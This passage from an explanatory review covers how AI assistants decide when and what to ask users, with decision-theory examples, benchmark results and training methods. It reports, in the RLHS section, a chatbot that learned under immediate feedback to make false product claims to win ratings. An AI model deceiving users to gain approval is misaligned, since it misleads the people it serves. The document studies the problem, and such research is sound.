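Most of OntoAgent's lead over the best rival came from hidden requirements about style, of which it found 55% against the rival's 17%. The two were close on interaction (74% and 70%) and content (64% and 65%). This suggests that the tree helped mainly as a doctor's routine questions do, by making the model ask about a subject it usually left out. The tree and the test cases came from different website descriptions in the same collection, so the tree probably suited this test better than it would suit a new kind of project. Six people with software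 backgrounds also tried OntoAgent in the role of clients and rated it above three of the other methods.

The online shop shows two weaknesses in the design. The tree may not contain a question about the number of visitors on the busiest day, because that does not obviously belong under interaction, content or style. And if OntoAgent asks whether the owner has any other requirements, the owner may say no because they don't know that the November rush is one. Closing a branch after that answer shortens the interview but relies on the client to know what is relevant.

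### Asking everything at once

*First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) uses a much simpler method that works with an ordinary chatbot. The method adds a paragraph to the user's request telling the model to think like an expert in the field, ask for any missing key information, and answer only after the user replies. If nothing important is missing, the model should answer immediately. The model asks all its questions in one message, and they typically cover the user's background, constraints, preferences, surroundings and history.

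A single round of questions suits cases where the questions do not depend on each other. A person who asks how to manage diabetes can give their latest blood sugar result, medicines, diet and exercise habits in one reply. It works less well when one answer determines the next question. The model would have to ask the dismissed man about both American medical leave and German court deadlines, because it would not yet know where he lived. In Fu and Du's web development example, the model asks about expected traffic, which is the right subject for the shop owner. But if the owner replies with the number of orders per year, the model cannot then ask about the busiest day.

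Fu and Du tested the method on 300 incomplete requests from 12 industries. Language models played the users and scored the final answers, which averaged 8.66 out of 10 with the questions and 6.22 without them. Fu and Du had intended answers to requests with the full user profile as the upper limit, but these averaged only 8.37. This may be because the simulated users added details that were not in the profile, or because the scoring models favoured answers that looked more personal. The experiment did not test whether asking everything at once works better than asking one question at a time.

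### Looking a fact up

Sometimes a system can find a fact without asking the user. It can get the busiest hour of the year from the shop's order log, which is more accurate than the owner's memory, and a programming assistant can read a project's files to see which database version it uses. AMIE had no access to medical records in the clinic study, so patients had to type information that the clinic may already have had. The supervising doctors noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines.

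But a record contains only what somebody entered. A pharmacy's list omits the herbal tea, and it shows that a patient collected a pill, not that they swallowed it. Two patients had to leave the AMIE study because the concerns they wanted to discuss differed from the reason for the visit in their chart and were excluded from the study. Another patient's video appointment fell through because she was outside Massachusetts, and the law required her to be in the state. Asking where she would be that day could have revealed the problem, which her home address could not have shown.

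Lookup also has to happen while the user can still act on the result. British insurers used to search customers' medical records for discrepancies after a claim, when it was too late for the customer to correct the form or buy a different policy. In 2008 their trade association issued guidance to stop them doing so automatically.

Often the best method is to look a fact up and then ask the person to confirm it. "Your record lists ramipril for blood pressure. Do you still take it, and do you take anything else?" is easier to answer than a request for a list of medicines. Under the 2012 Act, if a customer ignores an insurer's request to confirm or amend details they gave earlier, that can count as a misrepresentation.

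### An ordinary request from start to finish

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to delete all the photos on his phone at once. The assistant could just tell him which buttons to press, but many phones sync photos with an online account, so deleting a photo on the phone also deletes it from the account and every other device that shares it. The man does not know this, so he has no reason to mention who else uses the account.

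A combined procedure could go like this:

| Step | Question | Reason for asking | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the purpose | "What do you want to achieve by deleting them?" | He may have asked for a solution that does not fit his problem | The phone is too full to install an update |
| Look it up | "Can you send screenshots of your storage and photo settings?" | The settings are more reliable than his memory | Photos take up most of the space, synchronization is on, and every photo has uploaded |
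| Ask a screening question | "Does anyone else see or use the photos in this account, perhaps on another device?" | Deleting photos can affect other people and may be hard to undo | His mother looks at them on her tablet |
| Ask a hypothesis-driven question | "Do you need full-size photos when you have no internet connection?" | The answer decides between keeping small copies on the phone and freeing space some other way | He does not |
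| Check the summary | "You need space for the update, but want to keep the photos and leave your mother's tablet as it is. Is that right?" | He can correct a mistake or add something | Yes, and some of the photos are hers |

The assistant can ask for the screenshots and ask about other users in the same message, because neither question depends on the other. It should wait to ask about internet access until it has seen the screenshots. If synchronization were off, the phone might hold the only copies, and the assistant would need to ask where he could back them up.

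The assistant does not need to know how many photos he has or when he took them. Those facts have almost no value of information, which is how much learning a fact is expected to improve a decision. The assistant can now tell him to turn on the setting that keeps full-size photos online and smaller copies on the phone. It should also warn him not to delete pictures he doesn't recognize, since they may be his mother's. If he had only asked how to delete a blurry photo he had just taken, five questions would have been too many.

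## Deciding what to ask next and when to stop

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an adviser needs a way to decide which are worth asking. One way, from decision theory, is to estimate the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after learning a fact minus the best expected utility of deciding now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

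### What one answer is worth

The man whose employer dismissed him could file a legal claim now, or appeal to the company first and file later if that fails. An internal appeal is cheaper and might get him his job back, but it does him no good if the time for filing runs out meanwhile. Suppose an assistant puts the probability of a near deadline at 0.2 and scores the outcomes like this:

| | Deadline near (0.2) | No deadline near (0.8) | Expected utility |
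|---|---|---|---|
| File now | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Appeal internally first | 0 | 90 | 72 |

If the assistant has to advise him now, it should recommend the appeal, for an expected utility of 72. If it first asks where he worked and when he received the notice, it can recommend filing when the deadline is near and appealing when it is not:

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88

The question is therefore worth 88 − 72 = 16.

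Suppose asking lowers utility by 2, because it takes the man's time and he might give up. Let p be the probability that the deadline is near. When p is below 3/11, or about 0.27, appealing is the better advice without asking. Asking then changes the advice only if the deadline is near, in which case it raises utility from 0 to 80, so its expected benefit is 80p. This exceeds 2 when p is above 2/80 = 0.025, or one chance in 40. When p is above 3/11, filing is the better advice without asking. The expected benefit of asking is then 30(1 − p), which exceeds 2 until p reaches about 0.93.

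The numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If filing before a near deadline were worth only 40, the question would still be worth asking even if the chance of uncovering such a deadline were as low as one in 20.

An interviewer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop, which is once no remaining question is worth the burden of asking it. This calculation is based on what the next answer could change, whereas some requirements engineers stop when recent answers have not changed their picture of the system.

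Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule with language models in *Value of Information*. The model assigns a probability to each possible situation, predicts how the user might answer each question on a list, and re-estimates the probabilities after each predicted answer. The method then calculates the value of each question minus a fixed penalty for asking it. If the highest result is positive, the user gets that question.

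Dong and colleagues tested their method on a task that combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the method beat the best of several carefully tuned rivals when the penalty per question was between 0.01 and 0.05 points. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers also found that the probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

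### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty from asking a question, whether or not the decision changes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the result is in bits. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. The near deadline, with a probability of 0.2, has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

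Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the man worked day or night shifts and considers them equally likely. Asking him has zero value of information if the assistant would give the same advice either way. Yet a system that tries to reduce its uncertainty about his situation as fast as possible will ask about the shifts first, because the answer supplies a full bit of information.

Designers can avoid this mistake by counting only uncertainty about something relevant, such as the diagnosis. But a question that separates two diseases with the same treatment would still count as useful. This measure also doesn't account for the stakes, since one bit of information about a harmless rash counts as much as one bit about a blocked airway.

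A fact can change the outcome considerably without changing what anyone should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy factory that must choose a blend of ingredients but has outdated prices for two of them, glucose syrup and maltose. With correct prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. With the old glucose syrup price, it would seem to be $3,250, but the best blend is the same, so nobody needs to ask about that price before choosing. Correcting the maltose price does change the best blend, so that price is worth asking about.

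Ask2Decide is a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which an optimization program calculates whether each hidden fact changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with "twins", which sound just as important but don't affect the best plan. In one task, a dispatcher knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline affects the best routes. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins before submitting a plan. On most of the larger tasks, they did not clearly favor the useful facts.

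Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, directly compared the two ways of choosing questions. Their system, REVOIR, asks only when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

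REVOIR can also determine that it is better to answer immediately and let the user correct any mistake. When corrections were possible, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total. This approach suits ambiguity and preferences, because someone who asked about a different film or prefers non-dairy milk can usually recognize a wrong answer. It is a poor substitute for asking about a decisive fact. The dismissed man cannot correct advice to appeal first, because he does not know about the deadline.

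### When the known facts are sufficient

An interviewer can also stop once the known facts determine the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, call a set of missing facts sufficient if learning all of them would settle the answer, whatever their values. A minimal sufficient set is the smallest such set. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, uses this definition to check whether a model has asked enough.

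They illustrate it with a guessing game. The player knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these facts are always enough:

- Gills and eggs cannot separate the penguin from the turtle.
- Gills and feathers cannot separate the dolphin from the turtle.
- Eggs and feathers cannot separate an egg-laying shark from the turtle.

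All three questions together identify any of the animals, so they form the minimal sufficient set. A lucky player may need fewer, because an animal with gills must be the shark. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin takes all three, but a "yes" to feathers would identify it at once. The turtle is a better example, since the player has to rule out each of the other animals.

The size of the set is thus a worst case, and an adviser who gets an informative answer early can stop sooner. In MT-InfoSeek, models stopped before they had enough information more often than they asked unnecessary questions.

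An adviser can also act well without a sufficient set of facts. A lawyer may need only the place and the date of the notice to recommend that the dismissed man file this week. Predicting whether he will win may require the size of the company, the reason for the dismissal and much else, but those facts can have almost no bearing on whether to file now.

Considering facts in sets does correct a weakness in methods that value one question at a time. Two facts may be worth nothing separately but change the decision together. In the dispatcher's task, an unrecorded rule limits each passenger's ride to 25 minutes. The rule does not change the best plan by itself, but it does when combined with the dispatcher's other facts. Conversely, the 10:00 return time matters a great deal to someone who knows only the records but hardly at all to someone who knows everything else. REVOIR looks only one question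 ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Looking several questions ahead

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, developed a method that simulates the conversation a few questions ahead. Its inputs are the conversation so far and a list of possibilities, such as diseases. To choose a question, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate questions.
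2. For each candidate, the model sorts the possibilities into those that fit a "yes" and those that fit a "no".
3. For each of the two shorter lists, the model writes further questions and sorts again. This produces a tree of imagined conversations, up to three steps deep in the experiments.
4. The method scores every question in the tree by information gain, with an adjustment that favours even splits, and combines the scores along the branches.
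5. It asks the candidate with the highest expected score, removes the possibilities that the real answer rules out, and starts again.

The information gain from a yes-or-no question depends only on how evenly the question divides the probability. Suppose eight explanations for the woman's swollen lips are equally likely, and the blood pressure pill is one of them. Asking whether the swelling began soon after a meal might split them four and four, which gives 1 bit. Asking about the pill splits them one and seven, which gives 0.54 bits. Choosing questions by information gain would therefore tend to put the meal question first, although the pill is the explanation that could endanger her next time.

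Hu and colleagues compared the method with simply prompting the model to ask questions. Another copy of GPT-4 answered as the patient or customer. These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the questioner:

| Task | List supplied, simple prompt | List supplied, with the method | No list, simple prompt | No list, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing one of 111 things | 50.5% | 71.2% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
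| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3% | 97.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 72.3% | 88.0% | 45.7% | 67.4% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.7% | 67.3% | 38.4% | 43.5% |

The method helped on every task, but it was still well short of ideal in the guessing game. It took 10.8 turns on average when it succeeded with a supplied list, while seven perfectly even splits would be enough to separate 111 things.

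The simulation also takes computing time. The full method used about 9,200 tokens, while a version that explored fewer branches used about 4,700 and did somewhat worse. Users don't see this work, but it may cause a delay and may reduce the number of questions they have to answer.

A more serious problem for medicine is that the method treats each answer as ruling possibilities in or out. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who says "I don't have a fever" may still have COVID-19. They also assumed in their experiments that all possibilities were equally likely at the start, which is seldom true of diseases.

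### Tracking belief from documents and answers

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system of the same name that lets evidence support an explanation without proving it. Its inputs are the user's incomplete description, a list of possible answers, and a collection of documents such as medical textbooks or legal reference works.

Suppose someone reports a sore throat and a cough, and the possible answers are allergy, flu and COVID-19. The system finds relevant passages and uses a language model to turn them into a network linking the illnesses to symptoms. The model also estimates how strongly the passages support each link. The system represents belief using Dempster–Shafer theory. If a textbook describes a symptom only as a sign of infection, the system can assign belief to "flu or COVID-19" without dividing it between the two. It can also leave some belief unassigned when the evidence is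 vague.

The system then calculates how each possible answer to each question would change its beliefs. It first chooses questions that narrow down vague beliefs, then questions that distinguish between specific competing explanations. In the example, it asks about loss of smell, updates the network and repeats the process. It stops when one explanation reaches a probability of 0.85, or gives no answer if none has reached that level after 15 turns.

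The researchers tested it on multiple-choice exam questions from medicine and law, with some facts removed and given to a simulated user. These are the results with gpt-5-nano, a small 2025 model:

| Method | Correct in law | Correct in medicine | Turns in law | Turns in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 17.1% | 41.6% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 32.8% | 63.8% | 4.9 | 7.6 |
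| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 61.3% | 67.5% | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| InfoGatherer | 66.5% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 7.4 |

InfoGatherer's large lead over Uncertainty of Thoughts in law depended on the model. With Qwen3 32B, the gap was only 3.5 points (64.3% against 60.8%). The special treatment of belief seems to matter less than the rest of the design, since the version with ordinary probabilities scored nearly as well. In medicine, the system did better with a reference text that the model wrote itself (74.6%) than with real textbooks.

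Some of the exam questions are also a weak test of elicitation. The answer to one is the normal pressures in a patient's right ventricle, and the hidden facts include that this patient's pressures were normal. A doctor could look up the normal values without asking anything. *INFOGATHERER* measures effort in turns, which leaves out the work of building the network before the first question.

A fixed threshold of 0.85 can also end a conversation too early. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the dismissed man has no deadline coming up. It would stop and recommend the appeal, even though the question is still worth 80 × 0.1 = 8 by the earlier calculation, four times the value needed to justify asking it. When little is at stake, the same threshold can make a system keep asking for no good reason.

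### Handing the case to a person

An adviser can also defer, which means passing the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. Suppose a lawyer could give the dismissed man the right advice today, but the fee and inconvenience would subtract 10 on the earlier scale. Deferring is then worth 88 − 10 = 78, which is less than asking the man and then advising him (86) but more than advising him without asking (72). So the assistant should ask, and refer him to the lawyer if he cannot answer.

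If the first appointment is a month away, a near deadline will pass before it. Deferring is then worth only 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62, and the assistant would do better to give its best advice now. But if the woman's tongue begins to swell, she needs emergency care whatever the cause, so the assistant should send her there before asking about her medicines.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether three language models would give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. They created four situations for each of 50 invented patients, showing the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence without telling them how much was missing. At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations.

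Qwen 3.8 27B asked most often. It asked in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still asked in half of them when the record contained nothing more. Yang and Wu then compared the evidence Qwen chose with an item picked at random from the same patient's record. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often with the evidence it chose (67.6% of the time, against 57.1% with the random item), and a correct one slightly more often (43.8% against 38.1%). Both differences could be due to chance. When Qwen gave a diagnosis, it was right about as often either way, so the chosen evidence may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

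They also tested Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain. With all three options, Qwen avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of 105 correct ones. Some of those losses probably came from the requests for evidence that did not exist. The dataset records the right diagnosis for each patient but not whether a clinician should have taken over, so the study cannot show how often deferring was the right choice.

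### Facts missing from the list

These calculations cover only the possibilities that a person or model has listed. If the assistant's list for the dismissed man omits the deadline, its estimate of the appeal's value rises from 72 to 90, and it finds no reason to ask when he received the notice. Nothing in the calculation shows that a possibility is missing.

Economists call this condition unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty, in which a person can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Someone who has never thought of a deadline cannot give it a probability and so, as *Partial Awareness* (2018) puts it, "places no value on it". Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that the standard models of decision-making cannot properly represent unawareness, according to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012). Their work also implies that decision-makers cannot be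 aware of their own unawareness, as *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) explains. A lawyer can suspect that they have overlooked something, but cannot name it or calculate its value.

In the table for Uncertainty of Thoughts, GPT-4's success on the five-disease task fell from 97.0% to 49.1% when it had to produce its own list of diseases. That drop probably overstates the effect of missing possibilities, because choosing among five named diseases is also much easier than naming one from scratch. *HypoSpace* (2025) measured how many possibilities models miss more directly, using problems for which the researchers could list every valid explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 60–70% of them. Models mostly gave valid explanations but often repeated themselves.

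Screening questions are a partial remedy because they are chosen before the conversation begins. A doctor's routine question about medicines can add a blood pressure pill to the list of possible explanations, so it is worth asking even when nothing on the list involves a drug.

Whoever writes a screening list can estimate a question's value across many people. With the numbers used earlier, asking every dismissed worker about a filing deadline is worthwhile if more than one in 40 has a deadline coming up. Records of past cases could provide that proportion, so the assistant does not need a reason to suspect a deadline in a particular case before asking.

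A system can also use a list to choose what to ask next. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that asks about whichever topics on a fixed list the conversation has not yet covered. The paper interprets this as a rough substitute for calculating information gain, on the reasoning that the system is most uncertain about topics nobody has mentioned. But an uncertain answer is not necessarily informative, as the question about day and night shifts showed. The substitute works only if the list leaves out topics that rarely matter.

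Whoever wrote the list may also have overlooked a fact, which the system will then miss in every conversation, however carefully it follows the list.

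## Why language models tend to answer instead of asking

A method for choosing questions is useful only if the model asks any. By default, a language model usually answers an underspecified request at once and fills the gaps with assumptions. One explanation is that developers train assistants on feedback that rewards this habit:

1. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of single replies.
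2. A question does nothing for the user within that reply, because its benefit comes only after the user has answered.
3. A rater who does not know that a fact matters cannot mark down an answer that ignored it.
4. Ratings therefore favour confident answers built on assumptions, and training makes such answers more common.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman with the swollen lips. One lists foods that often cause allergies and suggests an antihistamine, and the other asks what medicines she takes. A rater who does not know that a blood pressure pill can cause swelling prefers the first reply, because it looks helpful and the second looks evasive. The woman did not mention the pill because she did not know this either.

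### Rating a question by what follows it

According to *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), raters in preference training usually judge only the next reply in a conversation. If the model has already asked a question and the user has responded, a good answer that uses the response gets a high rating, but the question that made the answer possible gets no credit.

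Zhang, Knox and Choi instead rated each clarifying question by the answers it led to. They started with factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several acceptable answers because people interpret them differently. They simulated one user for each acceptable answer. A small model asked a clarifying question, each user replied, and a second model answered the original question. The clarifying question's rating was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

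For comparison, they also rated questions with a reward model (a program that predicts ratings) trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below measure how well the final answers matched the acceptable ones, out of 100.

| How the model learned to ask | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also from ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
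| Also from ratings of the answer that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Every model in the table always asked a question, so the results suggest that ratings of single replies are bad at distinguishing good questions from poor ones, not that such ratings discourage asking. Another version could ask or answer, and the researchers trained it to answer directly whenever a question brought no improvement. It asked about 60% of the time and scored 24 to 29, compared with 21 to 25 for models that only answered.

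Some of the gain from asking may come from hints in the simulated user's replies. The simulated user had the intended answer, and the researchers discarded a reply only if it contained that answer. With Llama 2, asking raised the score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with a single acceptable answer, where there should have been little to clarify. The task also concerned ambiguity, not missing facts, so the simulated user always had the intended meaning.

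Developers can avoid the first two premises by training models on whole conversations, so that a useful question can get some of the credit for the result. The third premise still holds, because whoever judges the whole conversation may not know that a fact was missing.

### Expert raters and rubrics

An expert rater is more likely to notice a missing fact. An emergency doctor comparing the two replies to the woman would probably prefer the question about medicines. But a general-purpose assistant also gets questions about dismissals and online shops, and the doctor may be no better than anyone else at judging replies to those.

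Even an expert rater does not know who sent the request. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argue that raters see only one reply at a time and may be unable to infer what users need. An American employment lawyer who reads the dismissed man's message may assume that he is American too. The lawyer would then give a high rating to advice that would make the man miss a German deadline.

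A rubric lists the points that a good reply should cover, so raters can use an expert's knowledge without having it themselves. If a doctor writes "asks about regular medicines" in the rubric for swollen lips, any rater can check for it, and so can a program. But the rubric's author may overlook a fact, as the author of a screening list may. A rubric can also encourage questions about things the user has already said or that no longer matter, unless it deducts points for them.

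### How rarely models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were teaching, giving emotional support or asking for donations. The researchers gave the model each conversation up to the point where the person would write their next message, and had it write that message instead. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, which they called "grounding acts" and which people use to check or show that they understand each other. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one.

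To look for a cause, researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on example conversations made no clear difference. The longer preference training continued, the less often the model used grounding acts (such as clarifying questions) where people had used them. In the preference data, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. However, those preferences were synthetic, and the count included every kind of question, even offers such as "Would you like another example?"

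Shaikh and colleagues also examined models trained on human feedback. After preference training, these models used grounding acts 7% or 12% less often, depending on the method, and their agreement with people about when to use them fell by around 40%. The drop in frequency is small compared with the 77.5% gap for GPT-3.5, although the models were different, so human feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Models also learn from example conversations in which the assistant rarely asks anything. Only 11.8% of those used for Mistral contained a question from the assistant.

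Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. In a set of conversations between two people, the one playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns. The chatbots differed more from the human assistants in how often they asked follow-up questions, which ask for additional information. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. A question about the woman's medicines would be a follow-up question, since nothing she said was unclear.

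The older models could ask questions when told to, but were poor at judging when to ask. In the 2023 study, a prompt that encouraged questions raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions in emotional support from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. In the 2025 study's test of 1,740 opening messages from real users, models from 2024 and early 2025 handled an average of 23% correctly, because they answered almost everything. A small model reached 54% when another program predicted which messages needed a question and prompted it accordingly. That program's predictions probably looked better on this test than they would elsewhere, because a closely related program had chosen the test messages.

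Models have become far more capable since these studies, but Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that seven models, including GPT-5.4, still asked for clarification on fewer than 11% of underspecified requests. They too attribute this to training on single replies and rewards for direct answers. The low rate fits that explanation, but it could also result from training on too few examples of asking.

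### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who cannot foresee the consequences of advice may judge it more accurately after seeing them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a language model played the shopper and judged the advice. In one version, it judged the advice immediately after choosing a product. In the other, it first learned whether the product it chose met its requirements, a step called hindsight simulation.

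Immediate feedback trained the chatbot to make false claims. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly answered that none did. The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
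|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This supports the third premise, at least for false claims about a product. The study did not test whether hindsight makes a model ask more questions, but that is a reasonable inference because advice that ignores a decisive fact can also look good until the user acts on it.

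Hindsight would not help in every case. The woman's swelling will probably go down within a few days whatever she takes, so she may credit the antihistamine and rate the advice highly. She might not learn that the advice was wrong until a later episode. A program that simulates the consequences also has to include the relevant danger, such as the dismissed man's court deadline.

Feedback can also teach a model not to ask if it records only which reply was better, and not by how much. On the scale used earlier for the dismissed man, asking first scores 86 on average, after subtracting 2 for the trouble, and advising an appeal without asking scores 72. But four out of five such men have no deadline coming up, and for them immediate advice scores 90 and asking first scores 88. If each man reports only which reply turned out better for him, immediate advice wins 80% of the comparisons, and a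 model trained on them learns not to ask. Developers can avoid this by recording how much better one outcome was than the other. They can also average over many possible users before comparing the replies, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did.

### What developers say they want

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted an assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. OpenAI (2025) kept this passage in the October 2025 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the February version's headings.

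OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For example, if the dismissed man mentioned his flat in Munich last week, the assistant might only need to confirm that he worked in Germany. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

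Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic wanted Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It noted that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. It suggested that Claude keep working while finding a way to ask someone a question, or while making choices that are clear and reversible.

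Models do not always meet the aims set out in these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to. OpenAI also said that its current models did not fully reflect the October 2026 update and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

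OpenAI's 2025 passage about assumptions is about intent and goals, but the woman's intent was clear and the missing information was about her medicines. Stating an assumption can also help with missing facts, if the user can tell when it is wrong. The man in Germany can correct "I'm assuming you worked in the United States". The woman knows her pill only as ramipril, so she may not react to "I'm assuming you don't take an ACE inhibitor".

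### Conditional answers

An assistant can also cover several possibilities in one reply: "If you worked in Germany, you generally have three weeks from receiving the written notice to file a claim. If you worked in Ohio, you may have no claim unless the reason was illegal." This shows the man which fact matters, and he can use the answer without replying or revealing where he lives. It is especially useful for people who leave after one reply.

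An immediate answer looks complete to a rater who sees only that reply, so feedback on single replies may favour answering over asking. Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that raters like longer replies more than users do.

One experiment used simulated users who wanted film recommendations but mentioned only some of their preferences. GPT-4 either gave a conditional answer, recommending films for various possible preferences, or first asked about up to three important ones. Asking produced no recommendations in the first reply but much better ones in the second, especially when the original request had left out nearly all of the user's preferences. The questions were also shorter than the conditional answers.

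However, the scoring put conditional answers at a disadvantage because it averaged over every film in the reply, including those meant for people with other preferences. A real user can skip those films. The researchers also used simulated users who always answered the questions, and they measured only the length of the first reply, which left out the effort of answering the questions and reading the second reply.

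Conditional answers work best when one or two facts matter. Three independent yes-or-no facts can require eight different pieces of advice, whereas asking about all three first leaves only one to give. The user also has to pick the right case, much as users of a fixed legal questionnaire must decide whether they were employees or contractors. "If you take an ACE inhibitor" will not help the woman if she doesn't recognize the term. "If you take a medicine whose name ends in -pril" is better, because she can check the name on the box.

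An assistant can combine a conditional answer with a question, putting the most urgent case first. It could warn the dismissed man about the German deadline, then ask where he worked and when he received the notice. He would then know about the deadline even if he never replied, and his answers would let the assistant work out how many days he has left.

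## Training models to ask

A model needs practice conversations to learn when and what to ask. Recordings of real interviews are scarce, and those between doctors and patients are private, so developers either rebuild interviews from written records or have the model question a simulated user.

### Interviews rebuilt from clinical notes

*Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) turns hospital discharge notes into conversations between a doctor and a patient. The notes contain what the patient reported, but not the questions that led to it. GPT-4o picked out the findings and wrote a conversation in which a doctor asks about them, guided by a decision tree that links findings to diagnoses. The conversations leave out test results and treatments, which the doctor would not know yet. Another pass added missing questions and corrected places where the doctor referred to a symptom before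 the patient had mentioned it.

This produced conversations for 4,972 patients, each with one of ten conditions such as pneumonia or heart failure. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three stages. First, the model learned to imitate the doctor in the rebuilt conversations. Almost every question the doctor asks in them brings out a finding, which doesn't happen in practice, so in the second stage the model interviewed a simulated patient and trained on its own most successful interviews. Third, the researchers used preference training on pairs of better and worse interviews.

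On 20 test cases, the trained model gathered information and diagnosed about as well as a practising clinician. But the model gets no credit for asking about anything the doctor did not elicit and write down. Training on notes can therefore make a model about as thorough as the doctors who wrote them, but can't teach it to ask about what those doctors habitually miss.

### Giving credit to a single question

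Suppose an assistant asks the dismissed man five questions about his duties and one about where he worked, then correctly tells him to file within three weeks. An outcome reward, a training signal based only on the final answer or action, makes all six questions more likely next time. If the assistant asks the same questions but gets the deadline wrong, training discourages all six, including the one about where he worked. These errors tend to cancel out over many conversations, but learning is slow, and the model may pick up a bad habit first. A process reward avoids this problem by scoring each step, in this case each question, but the developer has to decide what makes a question good.

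Several methods below build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same case several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the basic version, every message in an attempt gets the same credit.

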